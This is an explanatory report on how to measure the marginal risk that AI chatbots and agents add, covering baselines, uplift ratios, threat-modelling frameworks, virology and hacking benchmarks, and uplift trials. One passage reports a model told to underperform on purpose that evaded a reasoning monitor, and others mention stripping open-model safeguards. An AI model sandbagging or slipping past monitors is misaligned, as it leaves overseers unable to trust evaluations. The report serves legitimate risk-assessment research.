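# The marginal risk of AI chatbots: what they add to the harm people already do, and how it is measured

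## What marginal risk means and what a comparison needs

The marginal risk of an AI model is the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline, such as a world where people have search engines and libraries but no chatbot. "Marginal" means "additional" here, as it does in economics, so a marginal risk can be very large. Does a chatbot add any risk if it gives someone information they could have found without it? People committed fraud, hacked computers, spread lies and tried to build weapons before chatbots existed, so knowing that a criminal used a chatbot isn't enough to determine how much it contributed.

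A chatbot adds nothing if it gives the same people the same information for the same effort, but the effort usually differs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) accepts that information relevant to biological and chemical weapons is already on the internet, but says novices can find it and adapt it to their own situation faster with a general-purpose model than with search alone. A model can also help someone work out why a particular attempt failed, which a library book cannot do. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, therefore considers effectiveness, which is a separate matter from whether the facts are public. It says a model creates heightened marginal risk when it is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools" such as search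 engines.

Better information may still make little difference to the harm. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues argue that a novice who wants a weapon must still acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. If those are the real obstacles, a model adds little risk even if it explains things much better than a search engine and halves the time spent reading.

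### Risk, baseline and uplift

Risk, in the usual definition, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Absolute risk is the total amount of it. Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under the baseline

Older industries often set absolute limits on risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Other limits are relative, such as the principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

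AI companies tend to assess relative rather than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the rarity of catastrophes, their dependence on context, and the lack of evidence for estimating their absolute probability. A comparison can be informative without that estimate. For example, a trial may show that people with a model succeed at a task twice as often as people without it, even if nobody knows how many people will attempt the task in earnest.

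Everything then depends on the baseline, and there are several to choose from.

- An evaluator can compare the model with conventional tools, meaning web search, books and ordinary software.
- The reference point can be the world at an earlier date, for example with only the models available in 2023.
- Human performance on the same task can serve as the yardstick.
- A developer can compare a new model with its own previous one.
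- It can also compare the model with a competitor's, or with the most capable models already on offer.
- For a model that anyone can download, the baseline can be a more restricted release, such as access only through the developer's own service.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts these choices by whether the baseline includes the AI models already available. Developers differ in which baseline they use, and there is no agreement on which is right for a release decision.

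A chatbot's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. In an invented example, 10 in 100 people complete a harmful task with web search, 30 in 100 with the best chatbot already on the market, and 33 in 100 with a new one. The new chatbot adds 23 successes per 100 people compared with web search, but 3 compared with the existing chatbot. Both figures are correct, but readers learn very little from either one unless they know the baseline.

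Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it, though authors define the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a paper from the research organisation RAND, which counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, with the UK AI Safety Institute, which limits uplift studies to how bad actors might use AI in harmful tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is the performance of people alone. A value of 1 means no gain. In the invented example, U is 3.3 compared with web search.

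When nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have before. In a small study the warning could be false. If none of ten people succeed alone and one of ten succeeds with the model, U is infinite, but the difference could easily be due to luck. The ratio also doesn't show how large the increase is in absolute terms. U is the same for a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 as for a rise from 10 in 100 to 50 in 100.

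Uplift is only one part of marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three effects: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to go after bigger, better defended victims. A fraudster who can now send ten times as many messages does more harm even if each message is no more likely to succeed.

Marginal risk also depends on who is trying to cause harm. A threat actor is a person or group who might cause harm on purpose, and analysts describe threat actors by their aims, skill and resources. The Frontier Model Forum gives two scenarios. In one, people of low or moderate skill want help with a known chemical weapon. In the other, highly skilled people want to develop a new biological weapon. The same model could add a lot of risk in one scenario and almost none in the other.

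Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, also affect the comparison. They include trained refusals, filters on answers and account bans. They are hard to design because much of what models can do is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, knowledge that speeds up drug discovery may also help someone develop a biological weapon.

Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can retrain such a model until it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot monitor how they use it. A company can quickly withdraw a closed model from its own service, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, but it cannot recall a model whose weights are public.

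### From answers to actions

Much of the early debate was about chatbots that answered questions and left the user to do the work. The comparison with a library fits that case well. Developers have since turned chatbots into agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a browser or a command line. Governance work has followed, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

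An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is better compared with a hired assistant, or with the hours the user would otherwise have spent, than with a search engine. Agents can also run specialist software for people who could not run it themselves. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe general-purpose agents that operate biological design tools on plain-language instructions. The definition of marginal risk still applies to agents, but a finding that a chatbot told people nothing new does not show that an agent adds no risk when it does part of the work.

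### Six steps for an analysis

The most developed account of what a comparison needs comes from the debate over open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much these models add to the intentional misuse that closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. They adapted threat modelling, a method from computer security, into six steps, which can be illustrated with spear phishing (scam email written for one particular recipient).

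1. **The threat.** The analyst names the misuse, how it would work and who would do it. A lone fraudster and a state agency have different methods and resources.
2. **The existing risk.** How common and how damaging is spear phishing already, without open models?
3. **The existing defences.** These may be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like criminal penalties.
4. **The evidence of added risk.** Given the first three steps, what does the model change? If a filter catches a scam email regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it, the model may change little.
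5. **The ease of defending.** Defenders adapt, sometimes with the same models, so an analyst has to ask how much of the added risk new measures could remove.
6. **The uncertainties and assumptions.** Examples are how quickly models will improve, how cheap they will be to run and how readily threat actors will take them up.

The fourth step is the one people argue about, but it depends on the second and third. Without them, a demonstration that a model can write a convincing scam email shows only that the model can do something scammers already do.

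Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against the six steps, one study for each kind of misuse that critics had linked to open models, and judged six of the studies incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing identified a clear threat from people with little skill who plan the scam and leave the writing to a model. It did not examine how well the protections in email services and operating systems stop such messages, or whether open models help anyone get past them. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of distributing it, which involves maintaining fake profiles and evading moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution probably costs more than writing. A 2023 study of pandemic pathogens by Gopal and colleagues made no comparison with information already on the internet.

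Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) published the only complete analysis, which covered sexual abuse images of children. They measured the starting point, finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums they studied, and reviewed existing laws and platform moderation. They also traced most of the computer-generated images to one family of open image models and discussed possible countermeasures and their weaknesses.

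The "six of seven" figure describes only the papers Kapoor and colleagues chose and is not an estimate for the whole literature. They picked one study per kind of misuse and did not require that it had set out to compare open models with anything. One of the seven, on voice cloning, dates from 2019. An incomplete analysis may also have reached a true conclusion, but, as Kapoor and colleagues note, it is not sufficient evidence of added risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, says that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

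### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues applied their own steps to two kinds of misuse and came out with opposite verdicts.

Automated vulnerability detection is the use of software to find flaws in other software. Attackers range from individual hackers to states. The existing risk was substantial in 2024 because attackers had long used fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it fails, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders must fix them all. Defenders had layered security, the same detection tools, and bounties for people who report flaws.

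The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with open models. They also doubted that keeping a model closed would help much. ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, both found a recently disclosed flaw in a piece of code the authors showed them. This test used one snippet and a question that already pointed towards security flaws, so it is weak evidence of how well either model would have searched a large program unprompted. Programmers ask for this kind of check every day, so a provider who sees the request cannot easily tell an attacker from someone fixing their own product. The authors thought new defences were feasible, since researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer. They judged the marginal risk to be low.

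That verdict is now out of date. It described the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In 2025, an AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams at a large hacking contest, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become better at finding vulnerabilities and that developers had given more accounts of attackers, some linked to states, using their models. Models' hacking ability has improved further since then.

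None of this automatically changes a "low" rating to "high". Attackers' use of a company's hosted model is evidence about AI in general more than about the release of open weights, and defenders have the improved models too. Bengio and colleagues also found that AI had so far mostly sped up or scaled up existing kinds of attack. But the fourth step can no longer rely on an absence of evidence, and the assumptions in the sixth need to be checked again.

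The second case is digitally altered sexual images of people who did not consent to them. People had long made such images with Photoshop before the models existed, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram, built on cruder techniques, had produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women. The main existing defence was for platforms to take images down, with a nonprofit coordinating removals between them.

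Against that background, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk. Users can retrain an open image model to depict a specific person, and once someone shares the retrained model, people with no expertise can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Developers of closed models can block such requests, but users of open models can easily get round the blocks. Real incidents had already been shown to cause harm. Defence also looked hard, because many of the models run on a phone or laptop and nobody can recall them. Kapoor and colleagues thought it feasible to act against the distribution of the images and of models tailored to making them, but expected some of this distribution to move to anonymous or encrypted channels.

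Both kinds of misuse had capable tools before the models arrived, so the verdicts differ for other reasons. One is that the image models removed the need for skill, whereas in 2024 nobody had shown that models did the same for finding software flaws. The other is that a tool that finds flaws is as useful to the software's owner as to an attacker, while a tool that makes sexual images does not help the person depicted.

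### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps are not enough by themselves to decide whether to release a model, because they include no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits or to count what society loses when a developer holds a model back. The steps also cover only known kinds of misuse, so they cannot be used to identify dangers that nobody has thought of. They can show that several parties, such as model developers and social media platforms, would need to act together, but they cannot make any of them do so.

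The framework has two further problems in practice. It has no scale, so "low" and "considerable" are judgements, and two analysts could complete all six steps from the same facts and still disagree about which word applies. An analysis also goes out of date, as it did in the vulnerability case, and for open-weight models this is partly because of changes after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that stronger reasoning makes misuse of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, more practical if users can get past the safeguards, and that later retraining can weaken those safeguards further. A comparison made on the day of release does not fully capture either effect.

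### Kinds of evidence

Most published safety testing addresses the fourth step only indirectly. Vaccaro and colleagues review the common methods. Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks, test the model without a user. Human raters judge whether an answer is harmful but do not try to use it. Red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful output, typically stop once they get it, and their reports rarely cover what a motivated person could have done with web search.

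They recommend experiments with at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing the first and third measures the uplift. The model-alone condition shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's work, a distinction that matters more as agents improve. Laws and treaties limit these experiments by restricting research on actual weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

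Evidence from outside the laboratory concerns real harm but seldom includes a comparison. Reported cyberattacks, for example, may rise because attackers have AI or because victims have become better at detecting attacks. Risk models are meant to connect laboratory and real-world evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from an estimate of the risk with little or no AI, then uses test results and expert judgement to estimate what AI adds.

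| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of models alone | What can the model do on a set task? | Whether a person gets further with it than without it |
| Controlled trials with people | How much better do people do with the model than with the baseline tools? | Whether the volunteers resemble threat actors, and the safe task the harmful one |
| Providers' records of misuse | What do people attempt on this company's service? | What they would have managed without it, and what happens on other services or on downloaded models |
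| Crime figures | Is the harm growing, and how fast? | How much of the growth is due to AI |
| Case reports | What part did a model play in this event? | How common such events are |
| Forecasts and risk models | How much harm might AI add in total, under stated assumptions? | Whether the assumptions are right |

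## Tests of what models can do alone

In a capability benchmark, evaluators give a model a fixed set of tasks and report how much it gets right. That score means little by itself, so many designers also have people attempt the tasks and use their score, called the human baseline, for comparison.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety to measure how well models can troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the model must work out what went wrong or what to do next. Researchers usually take such problems to a colleague, because the answers depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words.

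SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team made the questions. It recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322 questions.

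The web-search filter makes the test somewhat relevant to marginal risk. If non-experts could not find the answers online, a model that supplies those answers offers something a search engine does not.

In the multiple-choice version, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones and none of the false ones to get credit. Someone who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get only about 26% of six-statement questions right.

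For the human baseline, 36 virologists answered questions in the specialties they had named, with internet access, and averaged 22.1%. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. It also outscored 34 of the 36 virologists (94%) on the questions that matched their specialties.

The experts' low average is partly due to the scoring rule. Another explanation, from SecureBio, is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and one expert working alone often misses that consensus. Models have learned from the writing of many specialists and are better at finding it. A working virologist would normally ask several colleagues, so o3's result shows that it outscored individual experts, not a laboratory team.

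### Scores in 2026

SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports 57.4% in the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports 55.8% for Astra, while SecureBio measured 57.8% on a pre-release version. Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 59% for the earlier Mythos 5.

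The best scores rose by about 14 points in the year after o3 and have hardly moved since. The plateau may reflect the limits of the test more than those of the models. SecureBio had already noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and if the key is wrong, a better model gets no credit for answering them correctly. Small differences between models also depend on the software that runs the test. When Anthropic updated its version of that software, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

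SecureBio has since written related tests. Its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work on viruses that a panel of experts considered especially worrying, and Astra scored 65.9%. World Class Biology covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Astra scored 61.6% on it, lower than the 67.6% scored by OpenAI's previous model. GPT-5.5 had already outscored the experts on both tests, apart from one person who answered only two of the World Class Biology questions.

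Models do not beat experts on every test. OpenAI compares Astra with experts on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The expert score in the table is that of a scientist at roughly the 80th percentile, except on the tacit-knowledge questions, where it is the score the experts would get as a group by giving their most common answer to each question.

| Test | Expert mark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
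|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is included because safety training makes models refuse some questions they could answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper limit on the model's ability. On the tacit-knowledge questions, Astra scores above the experts when refusals count as correct and well below them when they don't.

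OpenAI is considering retiring two of these tests because models may be close to the highest score the tests can register. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found the same problem in many biology tasks, which no longer distinguished recent models from one another. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which are also the ones that theory links to real-world risk.

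### The attack on HAWK

Research problems can show that a model has gone beyond what specialists know, but a benchmark with an answer key cannot, because specialists wrote the key. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a browser check that a website is authentic. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

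HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but it left open whether anyone could do so for HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview, running as several agents that exchanged messages, found such a symmetry. One agent dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it.

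Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The Anthropic researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on matters like keeping track of ideas. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended. HAWK's team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

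This result is stronger evidence of ability than a benchmark score, because the model could not have memorized the answer and anyone can check it by running the attack. It is weaker as a comparison with people, because two years of review is not two years of full-time work on this one idea, and nobody knows how many hours specialists had spent on it. Cryptographers have also found fatal flaws late in the process themselves, including one that made it possible to break SIKE, another scheme submitted to NIST, in an hour on a laptop.

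The attack did no harm because nobody had deployed HAWK, but it shows that a non-specialist can direct a model to a new result in a field. However, Anthropic's staff differ from typical threat actors, and they had a model that the company had not released to the public.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Attackers particularly value zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not know about. Specialists have typically taken months or years to find one and turn it into a working attack, according to RUSI, a British defence and security think tank.

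The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert-level tasks, the average pass rate was 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and AISI does not know whether they mark a new trend. Their horizons are very uncertain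 because both models solved nearly everything in the test suite.

Longer tests use simulated company networks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The Decoder reported that a newer version later completed all of AISI's attack simulations. These networks are easier targets than many real ones because, as AISI acknowledges, they lack some of the usual security.

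In 2026, OpenAI tested Astra on real software. Staff gave the model a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and could step in only for safety and to check results. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The staff then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a flaw in the core of a hardened operating system and used it to gain higher privileges within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its safety framework for models that can attack many well-protected systems without human guidance.

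Results from outside testing were more mixed. Irregular, a security company, ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, at about a third of the cost per success. Some of its attacks used zero-days in browsers and phones. But it had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of tests used different targets and conditions, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but it remains unclear how often Astra would succeed against the best defences.

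Memorization can inflate hacking scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. On one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then got in through a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better on it than the previous model, and it used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) from outside the test set.

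### Weaknesses in human baselines

Claims that a model is "better than experts" depend on the experts' score as much as on the model's. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, checked 115 human baselines in published AI evaluations against a list of good practices. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and models.

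*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that test models with images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. Without knowing the time limit, a reader cannot tell whether the model beat people who had two minutes or two hours for each question.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers who compare a model with people to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. If developers have no such human baseline, it asks them to explain why and to justify whatever they use in its place.

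These details affect OpenAI's results. Astra's scores on two tests were only seven points apart, but it fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA and beat them on TroubleshootingBench, mostly because the expert mark was 54% on the first and 36.4% on the second. Different scientists took each test, 19 for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three of them.

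Some human baselines are much better. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the same RNA design task to 57 specialists since 2018. People had two to three hours, and models had two hours of computer use. The data were unpublished, and Dyno graded people and models by the same rules. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did better on average than three quarters of the specialists. One of its eight attempts beat all of them on the part of the task that tested how well they could predict the performance of given sequences.

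A comparison with a poor baseline can still be useful if the gap is large. Modest faults in how SecureBio chose or instructed its virologists could explain a gap of five points, but could hardly explain one between 22% and 58%.

### What a low score and a high score show

If a model cannot answer questions that a weapon-maker would need answered, it is unlikely to be much help with the weapon. Companies long relied on this reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that biology benchmarks helped to rule out risks as long as models did worse than experts, but that most of these benchmarks can no longer do so.

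A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Refusals can hide a model's abilities. Claude Opus 4, for example, refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Models may also stop too early. Before Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, it responded that there was nothing to find. After the researcher told it that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible, it redesigned its search and made progress.

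A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong. These results are evidence that Astra can hide an ability when told to, but they don't show that it does so unprompted.

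A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a person still has to use it to cause harm. Someone trying to build a biological weapon would first need enough skill to describe the problem and notice bad advice. SecureBio accepts that asking questions as detailed as those in the VCT already takes some expertise, though it thinks tutorials and the models themselves can teach a beginner enough to ask them. Trials with novices can test whether beginners learn enough in a way that a model's score alone cannot.

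Someone following a model's instructions would still need materials and would have to do the physical work. Anthropic notes that even with a perfect written protocol, the laboratory work includes difficult steps, some of which are hard for experts. In a 2025 laboratory trial, access to models did not significantly raise novices' success across the core tasks, although models were already outscoring experts on written tests.

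Tests of hacking are closer to real harm, because a working attack on a real browser is what a criminal would want, and an agent can carry out many of the later steps. The attacker still has to choose a victim, get past defenders who may notice the attack, and act before the software's makers fix the flaw.

Test scores can also overstate what the public can do with a model that has safeguards. SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities with OpenAI's filters switched off to measure what the model could do at its best. Ordinary users face those filters as well as the model's own refusals. A score without safeguards is closer to what people can get from an open-weight model. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that this result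 does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

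## Trials of planning and knowledge with and without a model

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. The organisers recruit volunteers who resemble a threat actor and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use a model. Both groups get the same task, and graders score the work without knowing which group it came from.

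Participants in the trials described here answer questions or write plans, so the trials test knowledge and planning. Hands-on trials test whether people can also do the laboratory work.

### How each choice affects the result

Volunteers with more training need the model less, which lowers the uplift, but they also ask better questions and catch more of its mistakes, which raises the uplift. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans.

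*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that set both a minimum and a maximum level of training for volunteers. (CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) For the biological tasks, volunteers needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but could not have completed a biology degree. The team excluded complete beginners because it thought they couldn't act on a model's instructions, and experts because they could plan an attack without one. The result therefore doesn't cover an attacker trained as a laboratory technician, who might get more out of a model than a student would.

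Assigning people at random keeps the keenest computer users from all ending up with the model. In a small trial the groups can still be unequal, so the Amazon team also tried to balance them for earlier experience with language models. Each person can instead do some tasks with the model and some without, as in part of the trial reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). This removes differences between people from the comparison, but what someone learns from the model in one task may help them in the next one without it.

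An internet-only group is harder to set up now that search engines put AI-written answers at the top of the page. Zhang and colleagues told this group to use Google's "Web" tab, which hides these answers. If people in the internet-only group use AI, the trial will underestimate the uplift. The trial will also find less uplift if the organisers give everyone the most useful source. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, everyone received the research paper it was based on. The internet-only group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%, a difference that could be due to chance.

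Like tests of models alone, trials can run with safeguards on or off. The uplift is usually smaller with safeguards on, because the model refuses some requests.

A short deadline favours the group with the model, since speed is a large part of what a model offers. Someone planning a real attack might have months, and could find with a search engine much of what the model supplied in an afternoon. A trial will also show little uplift, however good the model is, if the task is so hard that both groups score close to zero or so easy that both get nearly everything right.

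Graders may score a plan higher or lower if they know a model helped with it. Staff removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" before Amazon's graders saw the plans, but a grader might still guess from the length or format. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with a model were about 38 words longer on average and had more step-by-step lists. Participants inevitably know whether they have a model, and those without one may not try as hard, which would inflate the measured uplift.

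### The same scores with different headlines

Researchers can report the same scores in several ways. In a hypothetical trial, five people each write a plan using only the internet, five others use the internet and a model, and graders mark each plan out of 100. The internet-only group scores 5, 10, 20, 25 and 40, an average of 20. The group with the model scores 35, 40, 50, 55 and 70, an average of 50.

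| Way of reporting | Internet only | With the model | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 20 | 50 | Scores rise by 30 points |
| Ratio of average scores | 20 | 50 | Scores are 2.5 times as high |
| Odds ratio (marks gained ÷ marks lost) | 0.25 | 1 | The odds are 4 times as high |
| Marks lost | 80 | 50 | People lose 38% fewer marks |
| Pass rate, pass mark 40 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | Four times as many people pass |
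| Pass rate, pass mark 60 | 0 in 5 | 1 in 5 | Someone passes for the first time |
| Pass rate, pass mark 80 | 0 in 5 | 0 in 5 | The model makes no difference |

All seven rows are correct, and which one matters depends on what the marks represent. If a single serious mistake would ruin the whole plan, an average is a poor measure of the danger, and the organisers should set the pass mark at the point where a plan would work. But a pass rate doesn't show progress below that mark. With a pass mark of 80, the model in the example appears to have had no effect, although it brought one person within ten marks of passing. A slightly better model might help that person pass.

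Ratios also have a maximum, which depends on the control group's score. If the control group averages 20 out of 100, the ratio can't exceed 5. If it averages 40, perhaps because it has had more time, the ratio can't exceed 2.5. A developer that worries only about ratios above 3 would then not be worried even if everyone with the model wrote a perfect plan.

### Trials from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave dual-use information to non-scientist students. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how much the students would have found with a search engine.

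In a controlled trial published by RAND in 2024, 15 small teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. According to Gupta and colleagues, the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big 64% of the time. The models had their safeguards on, and their refusals hindered the teams. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a large effect, so it is weak evidence that the models were useless.

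OpenAI ran a bigger trial the same year, in which 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students did tasks about creating a biological threat. Everyone had the internet, and some of each group also had GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. These gains weren't statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made.

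Researchers make that correction because comparing many scores will probably produce a "significant" difference somewhere by chance. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect. In a safety test, missing a real effect may well be the worse error, so readers should not take "not significant after correction" to mean "no uplift", especially when most of the scores moved in the same direction.

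According to Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic also found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. But when Anthropic had volunteers draft plans for acquiring biological weapons in 2025, those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model under stricter safeguards.

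Each group had only 8 to 10 people, and Gupta and colleagues report ratios for this trial without a significance test. One or two unusually good or bad plans could have changed the ratios noticeably. The ratios also don't show how good the plans were. In a trial of the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Better models probably explain a large part of the change between 2024 and 2025. But the trials also used different tasks, participants and scoring, so their results can't be treated as a single trend.

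### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. The model group could use several leading 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They could also check one model's answer against another's.

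The abstract reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The uplift is large either way, and the whole confidence interval is well above 1, the value for no effect. On the adjusted figures, though, novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

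On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them. The largest gain was in a coding task, from 16.7% to 77.8%. The only set without a gain was the one in which everyone had received the key paper.

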